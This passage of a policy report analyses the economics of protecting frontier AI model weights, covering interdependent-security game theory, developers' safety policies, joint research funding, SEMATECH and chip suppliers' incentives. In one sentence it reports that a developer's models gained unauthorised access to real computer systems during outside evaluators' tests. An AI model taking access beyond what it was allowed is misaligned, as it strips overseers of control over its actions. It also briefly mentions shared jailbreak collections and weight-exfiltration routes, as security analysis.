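| Cost to each airline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 80 | Each screens, whatever the other does |
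| 80 to 100 | Assurance game: each screens only if it expects the other to |
| 100 to 280 | Prisoner's dilemma: neither screens, though both would gain |
| Above 280 | Screening does not pay even if both do it |

In AI, L would be a developer's loss when a hostile state obtains a frontier model, whether from that developer or from a rival. For example, a disaster involving one company's stolen model could bring restrictions on the whole industry. Kunreuther and Heal did not discuss AI, and theft from a rival would usually hurt a developer less than theft of its own model. But their result suggests that the same companies may adopt a cheap measure on their own, wait for each other on a more expensive one, and need enforcement for the most expensive.

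The incentive weakens further when one breach can spread to everybody, as in a computer network. Each additional unprotected party multiplies the benefit of investing by 1 − q. With the airline figures, the benefit falls from 100 to 64 with two unprotected partners and to 41 with four. *Interdependent Security*, in its published version (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003), reports that in some situations the benefit approaches zero as the number of unprotected parties grows.

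A small group may be able to get all the others to invest by going first. Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security*, which presents a later general model, calls the smallest such group the minimum critical coalition. In the network example, suppose there are five parties and investing costs 60. If one commits, each of the others still faces three unprotected partners and would save only 51 by investing, so it may hold back. If two commit, each of the rest faces at most two unprotected partners and saves at least 64, so all of them invest. Two or three leading developers might be able to form such a coalition for AI security, but the others would have to be able to verify that they had invested.

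The weakest-link problem may be less severe for AI companies, partly because protection can divert thieves. Kunreuther and Heal contrast airline screening with an advertised burglar alarm, which sends burglars to other houses. If a thief picks one of five houses at random, each has a 20 percent risk. Once one house has a visible alarm, the risk to each of the others rises to 25 percent. A developer that expects thieves to choose this way has a private reason to secure its models early, but the public gains little if the thief steals a comparable model from another developer.

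The other reason is that when one developer is well ahead, a thief cannot get an equivalent model from its rivals. In the ChinaTalk interview, Fist said he expected developers to use their most powerful models internally first, which would leave fewer ways to attack them. He thought these models would probably be stolen eventually, but that delaying the theft was worthwhile because it would give the developer time to extend its lead.

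### What companies have promised

Companies' published safety policies show how much they are willing to do alone. AI Lab Watch found that in these policies, companies planned for only SL3 or SL4, even for very powerful AI. It argued that they were not planning for SL5 because it would slow development so much that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive. It also noted one commercial advantage of strong security, which might make a company the US government's preferred partner. The explanation for the companies' plans is less well supported than the claim about the plans themselves, because the author said he did not know the costs in detail and was passing on impressions from conversations with security specialists.

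AI Lab Watch quoted the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. All three made some commitments depend on other developers. The last row of the table gives Anthropic's terms as of July 2026.

| Policy | Security planned | How it depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as quoted by AI Lab Watch | A "High" standard that names no attackers, with a "Critical" standard to follow | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
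| Google DeepMind, as quoted by AI Lab Watch | Recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4 | Adoption may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar measures |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Protection against theft by states at a future level, ASL-4 | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | At least its existing ASL-3 protections, plus research projects on security | Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry but does not promise to reach it alone |

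OpenAI's clause had the strictest conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI had to confirm rigorously what the rival had done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It also had to stay more protective than the rival. In game theory terms, OpenAI would start by cooperating and reduce its protection, within that limit, only after a rival had abstained. Google DeepMind's clause left open whether it would start by cooperating.

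The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the company's change of approach to a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all acted but each has reason not to. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to everyone, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally."

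GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed that promise and turned SL4 into an industry-wide recommendation, but did not lower any existing protection.

An appendix to the policy describes what Anthropic would do in three situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk, it will match them, and delay its own work if necessary. If a competitor introduces a much better protection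 that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but will not necessarily delay development.

A company in an assurance game would be expected to promise to match all its competitors. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would rather abstain while the others act, but it could publish the same promise with little risk if it expected the condition never to be met. The condition is hard to meet because it requires strong evidence about every competitor, and developers find it hard to demonstrate their security even voluntarily. The policy therefore does not show which game Anthropic thinks it is in.

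Rivals also have to believe that a promise will last. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Flexibility may help a company respond to new risks, but it gives competitors less reason to raise their estimate of p above 75 percent.

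The rewrite also partly tests AI Lab Watch's explanation. AI Lab Watch wanted companies to say what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and expected the answer to be SL5 for AI that makes a developer's staff ten times faster. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry come close to such a statement. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends protection even against attackers backed by the most capable states, but equates this with security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". On RAND's scale, SL4 would not stop those states' top-priority operations. Fear of rivals may explain why Anthropic won't promise SL4 unilaterally, but it doesn't explain why SL5 is missing from recommendations that would bind everyone. Anthropic may consider SL4 sufficient, or SL5 unattainable in time.

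### What companies did alone in 2026

Companies sometimes slow down without waiting for others. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI had paused internal work on its unreleased Astra model where that work did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model would reach its "critical" level of capability.

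Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in early April it put stronger defences ahead of other work across the company, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

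In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests by outside evaluators. It then paused external tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, and it stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI both lost working time to their measures while competitors were free to continue, which is evidence against any claim that companies never accept a delay alone.

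The results of Anthropic's spring security effort are weaker evidence about SL5. Anthropic lists fewer accounts with permanent access to the weights, computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default, internal services that verify each other's identity, and better monitoring of its machines. Security engineers already knew how to do all of this. Anthropic also acted largely for its own reasons. Its Mythos model had become attractive to well-resourced attackers, and its growing use of AI agents had created new risks inside the company. In Kunreuther and Heal's terms, such measures may be worth their cost to a company even when its rivals are unprotected. A developer can adopt them alone and still wait for others on more expensive protection. Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from pacing across the whole field, which it says requires coordination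 between government and industry.

In April 2026 Anthropic began two research projects that come closer to SL5, which it calls "moonshots" and which were meant to explore unconventional ways of achieving unprecedented security. One was a mock research environment with extreme security, and the other was a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. In May Anthropic postponed the first deadline from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on general hardening instead. Its stated reason was that hardening would bring greater safety benefits, not that rivals were doing less. Urgent work can evidently displace long-term research even without direct pressure from competitors.

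By October Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved both goals. It had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security and examined which systems would take longest to adapt to isolated networks. It had also begun adding some of the necessary controls to its normal systems, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The prototype for checking answers worked on live traffic, and a related system for signing that traffic had detected one harmless error.

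This work goes beyond ordinary corporate security, and Anthropic began it without waiting for its competitors. But the work took about six months, and Anthropic says it did not focus on corresponding physical protections because it put other work first. Anthropic describes no development of new chips or shielded facilities, and its October goals include no further moonshot project. The main remaining security goal, due in July 2027, is a broad list of improvements, to which Anthropic has added the physical security of its own data centres.

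## Why joint research is hard to finance

A company that installs a shielded server room protects its own model weights, but research into new kinds of protection can also help its competitors. Once someone has worked out how to make an AI chip tamper-resistant, other companies can use the design without repeating the work. The company that funds the research pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Even a developer that would gladly install the finished chip may therefore prefer to let a rival pay for inventing it.

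### How much of the work rivals can use

When one company's research benefits others that didn't pay for it, economists call the benefit a spillover. Spillovers reach rivals through publications, engineers who change jobs and shared suppliers. If a developer pays a chip maker to encrypt the links between processors, the chip maker will want to sell the improved product to all its customers. Spillovers are smaller when a company works on its own systems. IFP writes that leading AI companies can have codebases of up to billions of lines, and an audit of one company's private code does little for the others. An audit of the open-source components they all use would help every company, including those that paid nothing.

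In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin worked out when rivals do more research together than apart. In their model, two companies sell the same product. Each chooses how much research to do and then how much to sell. If they do amounts x₁ and x₂ of research, company 1 can make each unit at a cost of:

c₁ = A − x₁ − βx₂

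A is the unit cost without any research. The spillover β runs from 0, when a company learns nothing from its rival's research, to 1, when it learns everything. Research costs γx²/2, so each further step is more expensive than the last. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold. If the companies compete in both research and sales, each does this much research:

x = (2 − β)(a − A) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

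If they choose their research together, to maximise their combined profit, but still compete in sales, each does:

x = (1 + β)(a − A) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The second amount is larger when 1 + β is more than 2 − β, that is, when the spillover β is above 0.5. Company 1's research lowers its rival's costs, but it also makes company 1 a cheaper competitor. When β is above 0.5, the rival gains on balance. A company acting alone ignores that gain and does too little research, while partners take it into account. When β is below 0.5, research mainly takes customers away from the rival, so partners agree to do less of it.

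For example, let a − A be 100, b be 1 and γ be 4. With a spillover of 80 percent, cooperation raises each company's research from 7.6 to 12.2. With a spillover of 20 percent, it lowers research from 11.4 to 7.2.

The model is about research that makes production cheaper, so its exact threshold may not hold for security. Its reasoning still suggests that developers would gain most from working together where spillovers are large. Spillovers are probably large for protected chips and tamper sensors, since suppliers would sell them to everyone, but a tool for one company's internal network may be of little use elsewhere. A developer that would suffer from a theft at a rival, like the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model, has a further reason to want its rival to use the results.

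D'Aspremont and Jacquemin assume that the two companies in their model agree to cooperate and keep their agreement. With more than two companies, each can hope that the others will go ahead with the joint research without its help.

### Four companies and one programme

Suppose that a $600 million programme to design a protected chip would produce results worth $250 million to each of four developers (these numbers are invented). The programme would be worth $1 billion to the group, $400 million more than it costs, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $350 million.

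| Companies that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each company that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | $150 million | $100 million | None stay out |
| Three | $200 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Two | $300 million | A loss of $50 million, so they don't start | Nothing |
| One | $600 million | A loss of $350 million, so it doesn't start | Nothing |

An agreement among all four companies is unstable because any one of them could drop out, use the results for free and gain $250 million instead of $100 million.

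An agreement among three of the four companies is stable. If one of the three left, the remaining two would have to pay $300 million each for something worth $250 million to each of them, so the programme would collapse and the company that left would lose its $50 million gain. The fourth company has no reason to join, because joining would cut its gain from $250 million to $100 million. An outcome in which nobody pays is also stable, since no company can sustain the programme alone.

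A company should pay for the research if it expects exactly two others to pay, and otherwise keep its money. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company does better by abstaining whatever its rivals do. Any three of the four companies can fund the research, and each would prefer that the other three do, so they all have a reason to wait and see whether the others commit first.

We can estimate how often the programme would fail if the companies decided at the same time without consulting each other. Suppose a pledge lapses if fewer than three companies make one, and each company pledges with probability p. Pledging and holding back are equally attractive when:

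50 × 3p²(1 − p) + 100p³ = 250p³

The left side is a company's expected gain from pledging, in millions of dollars. It gains 50 if exactly two of the other three pledge and 100 if all three do. The right side is its expected gain from holding back, in which case it gains only if all three others pledge. The solution is p = 0.5. The probability that at least three companies pledge is then 5/16, so a programme that would benefit all four fails 69 percent of the time.

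The companies could sign a contract under which the programme starts only if all four pay. Each would then choose between gaining $100 million and gaining nothing. The contract is weak because if the fourth company refuses, the other three can still gain $50 million each by going ahead without it, and the fourth company knows this.

Charging outsiders for the results would be more reliable. If the licence fee is above $150 million, a company does better by joining than by staying out. As long as the fee is below $250 million, a company that stays out will still buy the licence rather than go unprotected. If the partners try to keep the results to themselves instead, they don't need to keep everything secret, because the fourth company will join if staying out would give it less than 40 percent of the value.

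The calculation so far treats each company as certain to need the chip. If each instead sees only a 50 percent chance that a customer or government will require it, the results are worth $125 million to each company and $500 million in total, which is less than the programme costs. A firm commitment from a buyer would make the programme worthwhile again, even if the buyer paid nothing towards the research.

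At a 70 percent chance of success, the results are worth $175 million to each company. Three companies would lose money if they split the cost, so the fourth can't expect them to go ahead without it. The lower value therefore makes an agreement among all four stable. But each would gain only $25 million, and a 17 percent cost overrun would eliminate that gain.

### Secrets, patents and different machines

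Even companies that are willing to pay have to agree on a contract, which is difficult for security research. To choose the most useful project, each developer would have to tell its rivals which kinds of attack it can't stop. Anyone who broke into the joint programme could then learn the weaknesses of all its members at once. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart pointed out that a company's valuable research ideas may fit into a few lines of code. An engineer from a rival company might learn such an idea while helping to design the system meant to guard it.

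The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, advertises a prize meant to encourage openness between rival AI companies. A related corporation is offering $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier developers help examine each other under independent supervision. The inspections would focus on security risks before a model's release, such as leaks from the laboratory. They would mainly help companies trust each other, and the companies would still need a separate agreement to fund new technology.

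The partners also have to decide who owns the results. A chip maker that contributes its own designs will want to keep the rights and sell to everyone, while the developers that paid may want royalties or a period of exclusive use. A patent would make it easier to charge outsiders, but patents are public, so foreign intelligence services can read them. Keeping the design secret avoids this but makes licences harder to sell, because buyers want to inspect a protection before trusting it.

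Developers also need different things. Google could build a new protection into its own chips and data centres, while a developer that rents its machines needs the chip maker and the data-centre operator to make the change. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would keep each isolated zone for weights inside a single building, which might prevent a developer from spreading one training run over several sites. A company that trains in several places would pay a lot for research that removes this restriction, while a company with one large site might pay nothing.

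Suppose the results of the $600 million programme are worth $400 million, $300 million, $200 million and $100 million to the four companies. The total is still $1 billion, but an equal split of the cost would charge the last company $50 million more than it gains. If each company pays 60 percent of what the results are worth to it, all four gain. However, only each company knows what the results are worth to it, and it can lower its bill by understating that value.

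If the results were worth more than $600 million to one company, that company could pay for everything and the rest could benefit for free. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described this as a tendency for the small to exploit the great. In AI security, the rest might not benefit much. If Google financed the research alone, it would probably design the protection for its own chips, and developers that use other processors would have to adapt it.

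### What competition law allows

Rivals that plan joint projects also have to consider competition law, called antitrust law in the United States. Congress passed a law on joint research in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993, when it became the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under this law, courts must weigh a joint research venture's actual effects on competition rather than treat it as automatically illegal. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who later wins a lawsuit over the activities they described can collect only actual damages, instead of the usual three times that amount.

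The law covers experiments, tests and prototypes, so a jointly built trial data centre would probably qualify. But partners can still lose a case if their venture harms competition. The law also doesn't protect exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales beyond what the research reasonably requires. This could matter when developers compare how much productivity they lose to strict security, or what they pay for chips.

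In *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked the White House for "carefully defined, limited exemptions" from antitrust law so that AI companies could coordinate on security and share the benefits. IST argued that the companies would soon face very similar and expensive problems, such as how to build secure facilities suited to AI development and how to restrict access to information without slowing researchers down.

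The law already gives joint research considerable protection, so an antitrust exemption would probably help most after the research, when companies agree on deployment. An agreement that all four companies will install the new chip by a certain date, or that none will release a model before then, limits how they compete and is harder to describe as research. Companies may also value the certainty of an exemption, because even a legal defence that would probably succeed takes years and costs money. Antitrust law therefore seems to be an obstacle, but a smaller one than the incentive to wait for others to pay.

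### What the existing groups share

Several groups already bring rival developers together on security, but they mainly share advice, which costs little to pass on once somebody has it. A research programme, by contrast, needs money before anyone knows whether it will work.

The SL5 Task Force comes closest to a joint programme for protection against top state attackers. IST incubated it, and it began work in March 2025. It had about 40 participants that May. By March 2026 it reported having 100 people in its technical track, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and staff of data-centre companies. They worked in five groups, on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. An executive track of decision-makers from AI companies, chip makers and government gave strategic advice.

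The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In March 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) wanted developers to be able to switch SL5 on within one to three months of deciding to. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months, and the 2026 draft standard allows six.

The Task Force's main product so far is that draft, which focuses on measures that take years to prepare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* also mentions proposed clearance levels for AI companies' staff and a free online catalogue of the US military's security controls. NIST, the US government's standards institute, gave the Task Force two speaking slots at a July 2026 workshop on data-centre security, one on the standard and one on secure work areas (NIST, 2026).

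As well as giving advice, the Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre "this year together with frontier AI labs," according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a 2026 recruitment notice from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Thiergart now runs Security Level 5, an organisation she founded after working at IST. The notice doesn't include the names of the participating companies or the source of funding for the prototype.

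The companies' visible contribution has been their employees' time and knowledge. The draft standard's acknowledgements include Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, but state that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsement. The Task Force has announced no commitment by a developer to adopt the standard, buy equipment that meets it or pay a fixed share of the research. IST credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with supporting the Task Force. Amazon's cloud division, Meta and Microsoft also gave money to IST in 2025, but IST lists them as donors to the institute as a whole.

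The employee time that companies give to the Task Force is worth far less than a development programme would cost. If 100 engineers who each cost their employers $500,000 a year spent a tenth of their time on Task Force work, the companies would be contributing $5 million a year. At that rate, they would take 120 years to contribute the cost of the hypothetical $600 million programme.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 and asked it to arrange trusted ways to share information. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that these six companies were its members. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year with the members' experts and lawyers defining what rivals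 could tell each other, and all members signed an agreement in March 2025.

The agreement covers flaws in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Outsiders have little way to judge how much this helps. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so it is unclear how the Forum would enforce it, if at all. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing.

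The Frontier Model Forum also collects good practice. Its *Issue Brief* on basic security draws on members' publications and conversations with their security experts, and is meant to record methods they agree on. This spares each company some trial and error, but it covers only methods that somebody already knows.

The closest thing to shared funding is the AI Safety Fund, which members of the Frontier Model Forum and philanthropists set up in 2023. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, or roughly half a million dollars each. The grants funded work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. A grant of this size can pay a few researchers to build a monitoring tool but is too small to develop a new chip.

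Chip makers and cloud companies cooperate in the Confidential Computing Consortium, a project of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. *Securing the Agentic Future* describes the consortium's advice to the American and British governments. The consortium wants the United States to define levels of assurance for confidential AI, and Britain to help standardise the reports that chips from AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA produce to prove what code they are running. Its members also develop open-source software together, which is a form of joint research. But each company designs its own processors, and the consortium has no common budget for developing one.

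Philanthropy pays for some of the research that everyone can use. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a company could introduce within six to 12 months, and RAND paid for the work from its own income and from donations. It financed *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, its design work on SL5 data centres, in the same way. Such publications reduce what the companies have to spend on research. A chip maker can also learn from them what several future customers would need, but not how many chips those customers will buy.

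### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip makers, including IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments, ran a joint programme with a far larger budget. They founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, in 1987, after Japanese competitors had taken much of the market for memory chips. Together they accounted for about 80 percent of American chip manufacturing. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it.

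Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales every year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. This rule adjusted payments for company size without requiring companies to state how much the research was worth to them, which would have been harder to check than sales.

Public matching would also help in the four-company example. If a government paid half of the $600 million, two companies could cover the rest at $150 million each, for a net gain of $100 million each. Two willing companies would then be enough, instead of three. Matching would therefore make free-riding less damaging, but companies would still have a reason to do it because they could stay out and use the results for free.

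Secrecy was also a problem for SEMATECH. Its founders had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but members did not want to reveal their best methods to rivals. The consortium turned towards improving the equipment that members bought from suppliers, as Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman describe in *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (1994). Competitors could agree more easily on what they wanted from a supplier. AI developers might find the same, since asking a chip maker for better tamper protection reveals less than describing their own networks.

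In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared the research spending of SEMATECH's members with that of other American chip companies to test two explanations of what the consortium did. Members' spending should have risen if SEMATECH committed them to research they would otherwise have left to others, and fallen if it mainly saved them from duplicating each other's work. They estimated that membership reduced the companies' total research spending by about $300 million a year.

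The drop is larger than the government's contribution, so total spending on research probably fell despite the subsidy. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the result supports the second explanation, which provides no argument for public money, because companies that save by sharing have their own reason to pay. Consistent with this, SEMATECH's remaining members carried on at their own expense after its federal funding ended in 1996. However, the estimate depends on the comparison with non-members, which were generally smaller and may have fared differently in those years for other reasons.

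The result is encouraging for AI security work that developers already do separately. If four companies each build a mock research environment on an isolated network, sharing one could save them three sets of costs. The result is much less informative about a tamper-resistant AI chip that none of them is paying to develop, because there is no duplicated spending to eliminate.

SEMATECH's members also had an existing use for the results, because they bought manufacturing equipment every year and better equipment lowered the cost of their chips. An equipment maker that worked with the consortium could so expect orders from its members. A company that designs SL5 hardware can't yet count on orders from the developers that advise it.

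## Why suppliers do not build without a committed buyer

AI developers often rent their computers, so a request for better protection has to pass through several contracts before it reaches an engineer who can act on it.

Suppose a developer would like tamper-resistant chips in its next machines. None are on sale, so the developer leaves them out of its contract with the data-centre operator. The operator buys what its tenants' contracts require, and asks the chip maker for speed, memory and early delivery. Because nobody has asked for tamper resistance, the chip maker designs a faster chip without it. The developer then has no tamper-resistant chip to request in the new generation either. None of the three companies has rejected the idea, and any of them could have acted first.

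Some of these steps are supported by evidence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by two brothers at the firm Gladstone AI, draws on 12 months of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, data-centre executives and former intelligence operatives. It reports that data-centre builders and operators usually take their security requirements from contracts with the data centre's users rather than from best practices. Thiergart and colleagues advise buyers to write security features into their contracts for AI chips, and to make sure that suppliers pass security requirements on to their subcontractors. The chip features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the chip maker sends the finished design to the factory. The full circle, in which suppliers don't build because no buyer has asked and buyers don't ask because no product exists,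 is an inference from these separate observations.

A chip maker deciding whether to go first has to guess whether every company between it and the final user will go along. If the developer, the operator, the server maker and a component supplier each have an independent 70 percent chance of going along, the chance that all four will is only 24 percent. A signed commitment from the developer would raise that to 34 percent, and probably higher, because the other three would know that someone would pay.

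### A supplier's calculation

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a protected chip costs $400 million to develop and that the chip maker earns a margin of $20,000 on each unit before development costs. It sees a 25 percent chance of selling 50,000 units and a 75 percent chance of selling none. Selling 50,000 units would earn a total margin of $1 billion, so the expected margin is $250 million. That is $150 million less than the development cost, so the chip maker does not build it.

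If a developer signs a firm order for 10,000 units, the supplier is guaranteed $200 million. The other 40,000 units still have a 25 percent chance of selling, which adds $200 million in expected revenue, so the project breaks even.

If D is the development cost, m the margin per unit, N the number of units the chip maker might sell and p the chance of selling those without an order, the firm order F that it needs to break even is:

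F = (D/m − pN) / (1 − p)

| Chance of selling the remaining units | Firm order needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 20,000 units |
| 10 percent | About 16,700 units |
| 25 percent | 10,000 units |
| 35 percent | About 3,800 units |
| 40 percent | None |

An early order can therefore both bring in revenue and make later sales more likely. If the first buyer is prominent enough to raise the chance of further sales from 25 to 35 percent, the chip maker can break even on a first order of only about 3,800 units. But breaking even may not be enough for a chip maker whose engineers could be working on something more profitable. If the company wants to get back an expected $480 million on the $400 million it spends, and the chance of further sales stays at 25 percent, the first order has to be about 15,300 units.

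A chip maker that already dominates its market has less to gain from a protected chip. Suppose the buyers would otherwise have bought its ordinary chip, at a margin of $15,000. The protected chip's $20,000 margin then adds only $5,000 per unit, or $250 million for all 50,000, and the project loses money even if every sale is certain. A promise to buy a large quantity doesn't fix this, so buyers would have to pay a higher price to make the project worthwhile. The chip maker gains the full $20,000 only on sales that the protection wins from a rival.

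The chip maker may also have to accept a lower price after it has spent the $400 million. By then it gains from any sale above the cost of production, so a handful of large buyers can bargain the margin down. If it expects a margin of $10,000 per unit, the total expected margin in the original example falls to $125 million. An order that fixes the price in advance removes this risk.

Working in stages reduces the need for an order. Suppose the chip maker first builds a prototype for $40 million, then learns whether buyers exist and can drop the project if they don't. If there is a one-in-four chance that they do, in which case it spends the remaining $360 million and receives $1 billion in revenue, the expected profit is $120 million. This works only if buyers are willing to commit after seeing a prototype. If they wait for the finished chip, the prototype gives the chip maker no information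 about demand, and it faces nearly the same gamble as before.

In these examples, one large developer could place the order alone. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, so 10,000 units would be a small part of one cluster. However, a developer that trains on 200,000 chips gains little from protecting 10,000 of them if the model's weights are also on the rest. A first order of this size would make more sense for a separate group of machines that only runs a finished model.

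### Writing the order

A buyer has to specify what a product must do before ordering it. For some protections this is easy. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded server racks to weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, so that only one ten-billionth of the signal's power gets out. A supplier can quote a price for meeting that requirement, and the buyer can test whether the racks meet it.

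Buildings are harder to specify. The draft standard uses part of the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with the part depending on the threat. A developer that fears only the theft of weights and keys would order a different building from one that also fears sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether any long-distance connection between sites can be secure against a leading state. A developer that buys encryption equipment for such a connection today may later have to carry data between sites on encrypted drives instead.

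Another difficulty, according to Harris and Harris, is that the most advanced attack methods are secret. A former military security specialist told them he wouldn't consider an AI chip secure against states unless the National Security Agency or the CIA had helped design it. If he is right, a developer can't write an adequate specification alone, however much it is willing to pay, because it doesn't know which attacks the chip has to resist.

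Companies that write their own specifications also split the market. In the example, an order for 10,000 units was large enough only because other buyers might order another 40,000. If each developer wants a different chip, the chance of further sales drops to zero and each developer needs to order 20,000 units. A shared specification would avoid this, but IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Drafts now exist, including the one by Thiergart and colleagues and *AI Data Center Security Analysis* from the US standards institute NIST (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026).

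### Paying for security that nobody can check

A buyer with a good specification still has to find out whether the product meets it. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. The security engineer Ross Anderson applied the argument to security products in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001).

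Suppose a developer would pay $10,000 extra for a chip that resists tampering. Real resistance adds $6,000 to the cost of each chip, while an imitation adds almost nothing. If the developer believes that half the chips on offer are genuine but can't tell which, it will pay at most $5,000 extra. The maker of the genuine chip can't cover its costs and withdraws. Developers then expect only imitations and pay nothing extra. Genuine chips stay on the market only if developers believe that at least 60 percent of the chips on offer are genuine. This can happen even if every chip maker is honest, since some may overrate their own designs.

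In an essay on hardware that could prove how an AI chip is being used, IFP compares today's AI market to the used-car market before cars had odometers. Buyers became more willing to buy once sellers could show how far a car had travelled. The comparison fits some kinds of security better than others. A chip's resistance to attack is harder to show than a single number like mileage, because it depends on what the attacker tries, and a state may try something no tester has thought of.

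Buyers can check the parts of security that work the same way every time. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to see whether the main computer can read the chip's protected memory and whether the chip rejects unsigned code. Customers of the smaller AI cloud companies can also check the machines they rent. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security*, offers a free tool that compares a machine's software with versions known to have flaws.

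Side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as radio waves or variations in power use, are much harder to test for. IAPS thinks that current AI hardware probably has poor defences against them, and that independent researchers struggle to study the hardware because its designs are not public. Buyers can't learn much from other companies' breaches either, because most AI companies did not have to report security incidents when IAPS wrote its study. OpenAI, for example, did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

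This problem is smaller in the market for AI chips than on a used-car lot. A few large customers deal with a few chip makers year after year, and a customer that spends billions can ask to inspect a confidential design or hire specialists to attack it. A warranty would be less useful, because the buyer could claim on it only after noticing the theft. Even after a careful inspection, a developer would know only that its own specialists had failed to break the chip.

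### Defences that several vendors share

Grunewald and Brass Gershovich consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concluded that the most urgent gaps involve attacks unique to AI hardware, attacks that require the skills of a state, and weaknesses for which several vendors share responsibility. The table lists the three techniques they describe as neglected. Its last column is an inference from what each kind of company sells.

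| Neglected attack | How it works | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Side channels | The attacker measures emissions from the hardware to work out secrets such as encryption keys | Chip maker, server maker, data-centre operator |
| Tampering in the supply chain | Someone alters hardware, cables, cooling or power equipment before installation | Component makers, carriers, builders |
| Removal of the weights | An intruder sends out the files through the main network, the management network or a covert channel | Developer, operator, maker of network equipment |

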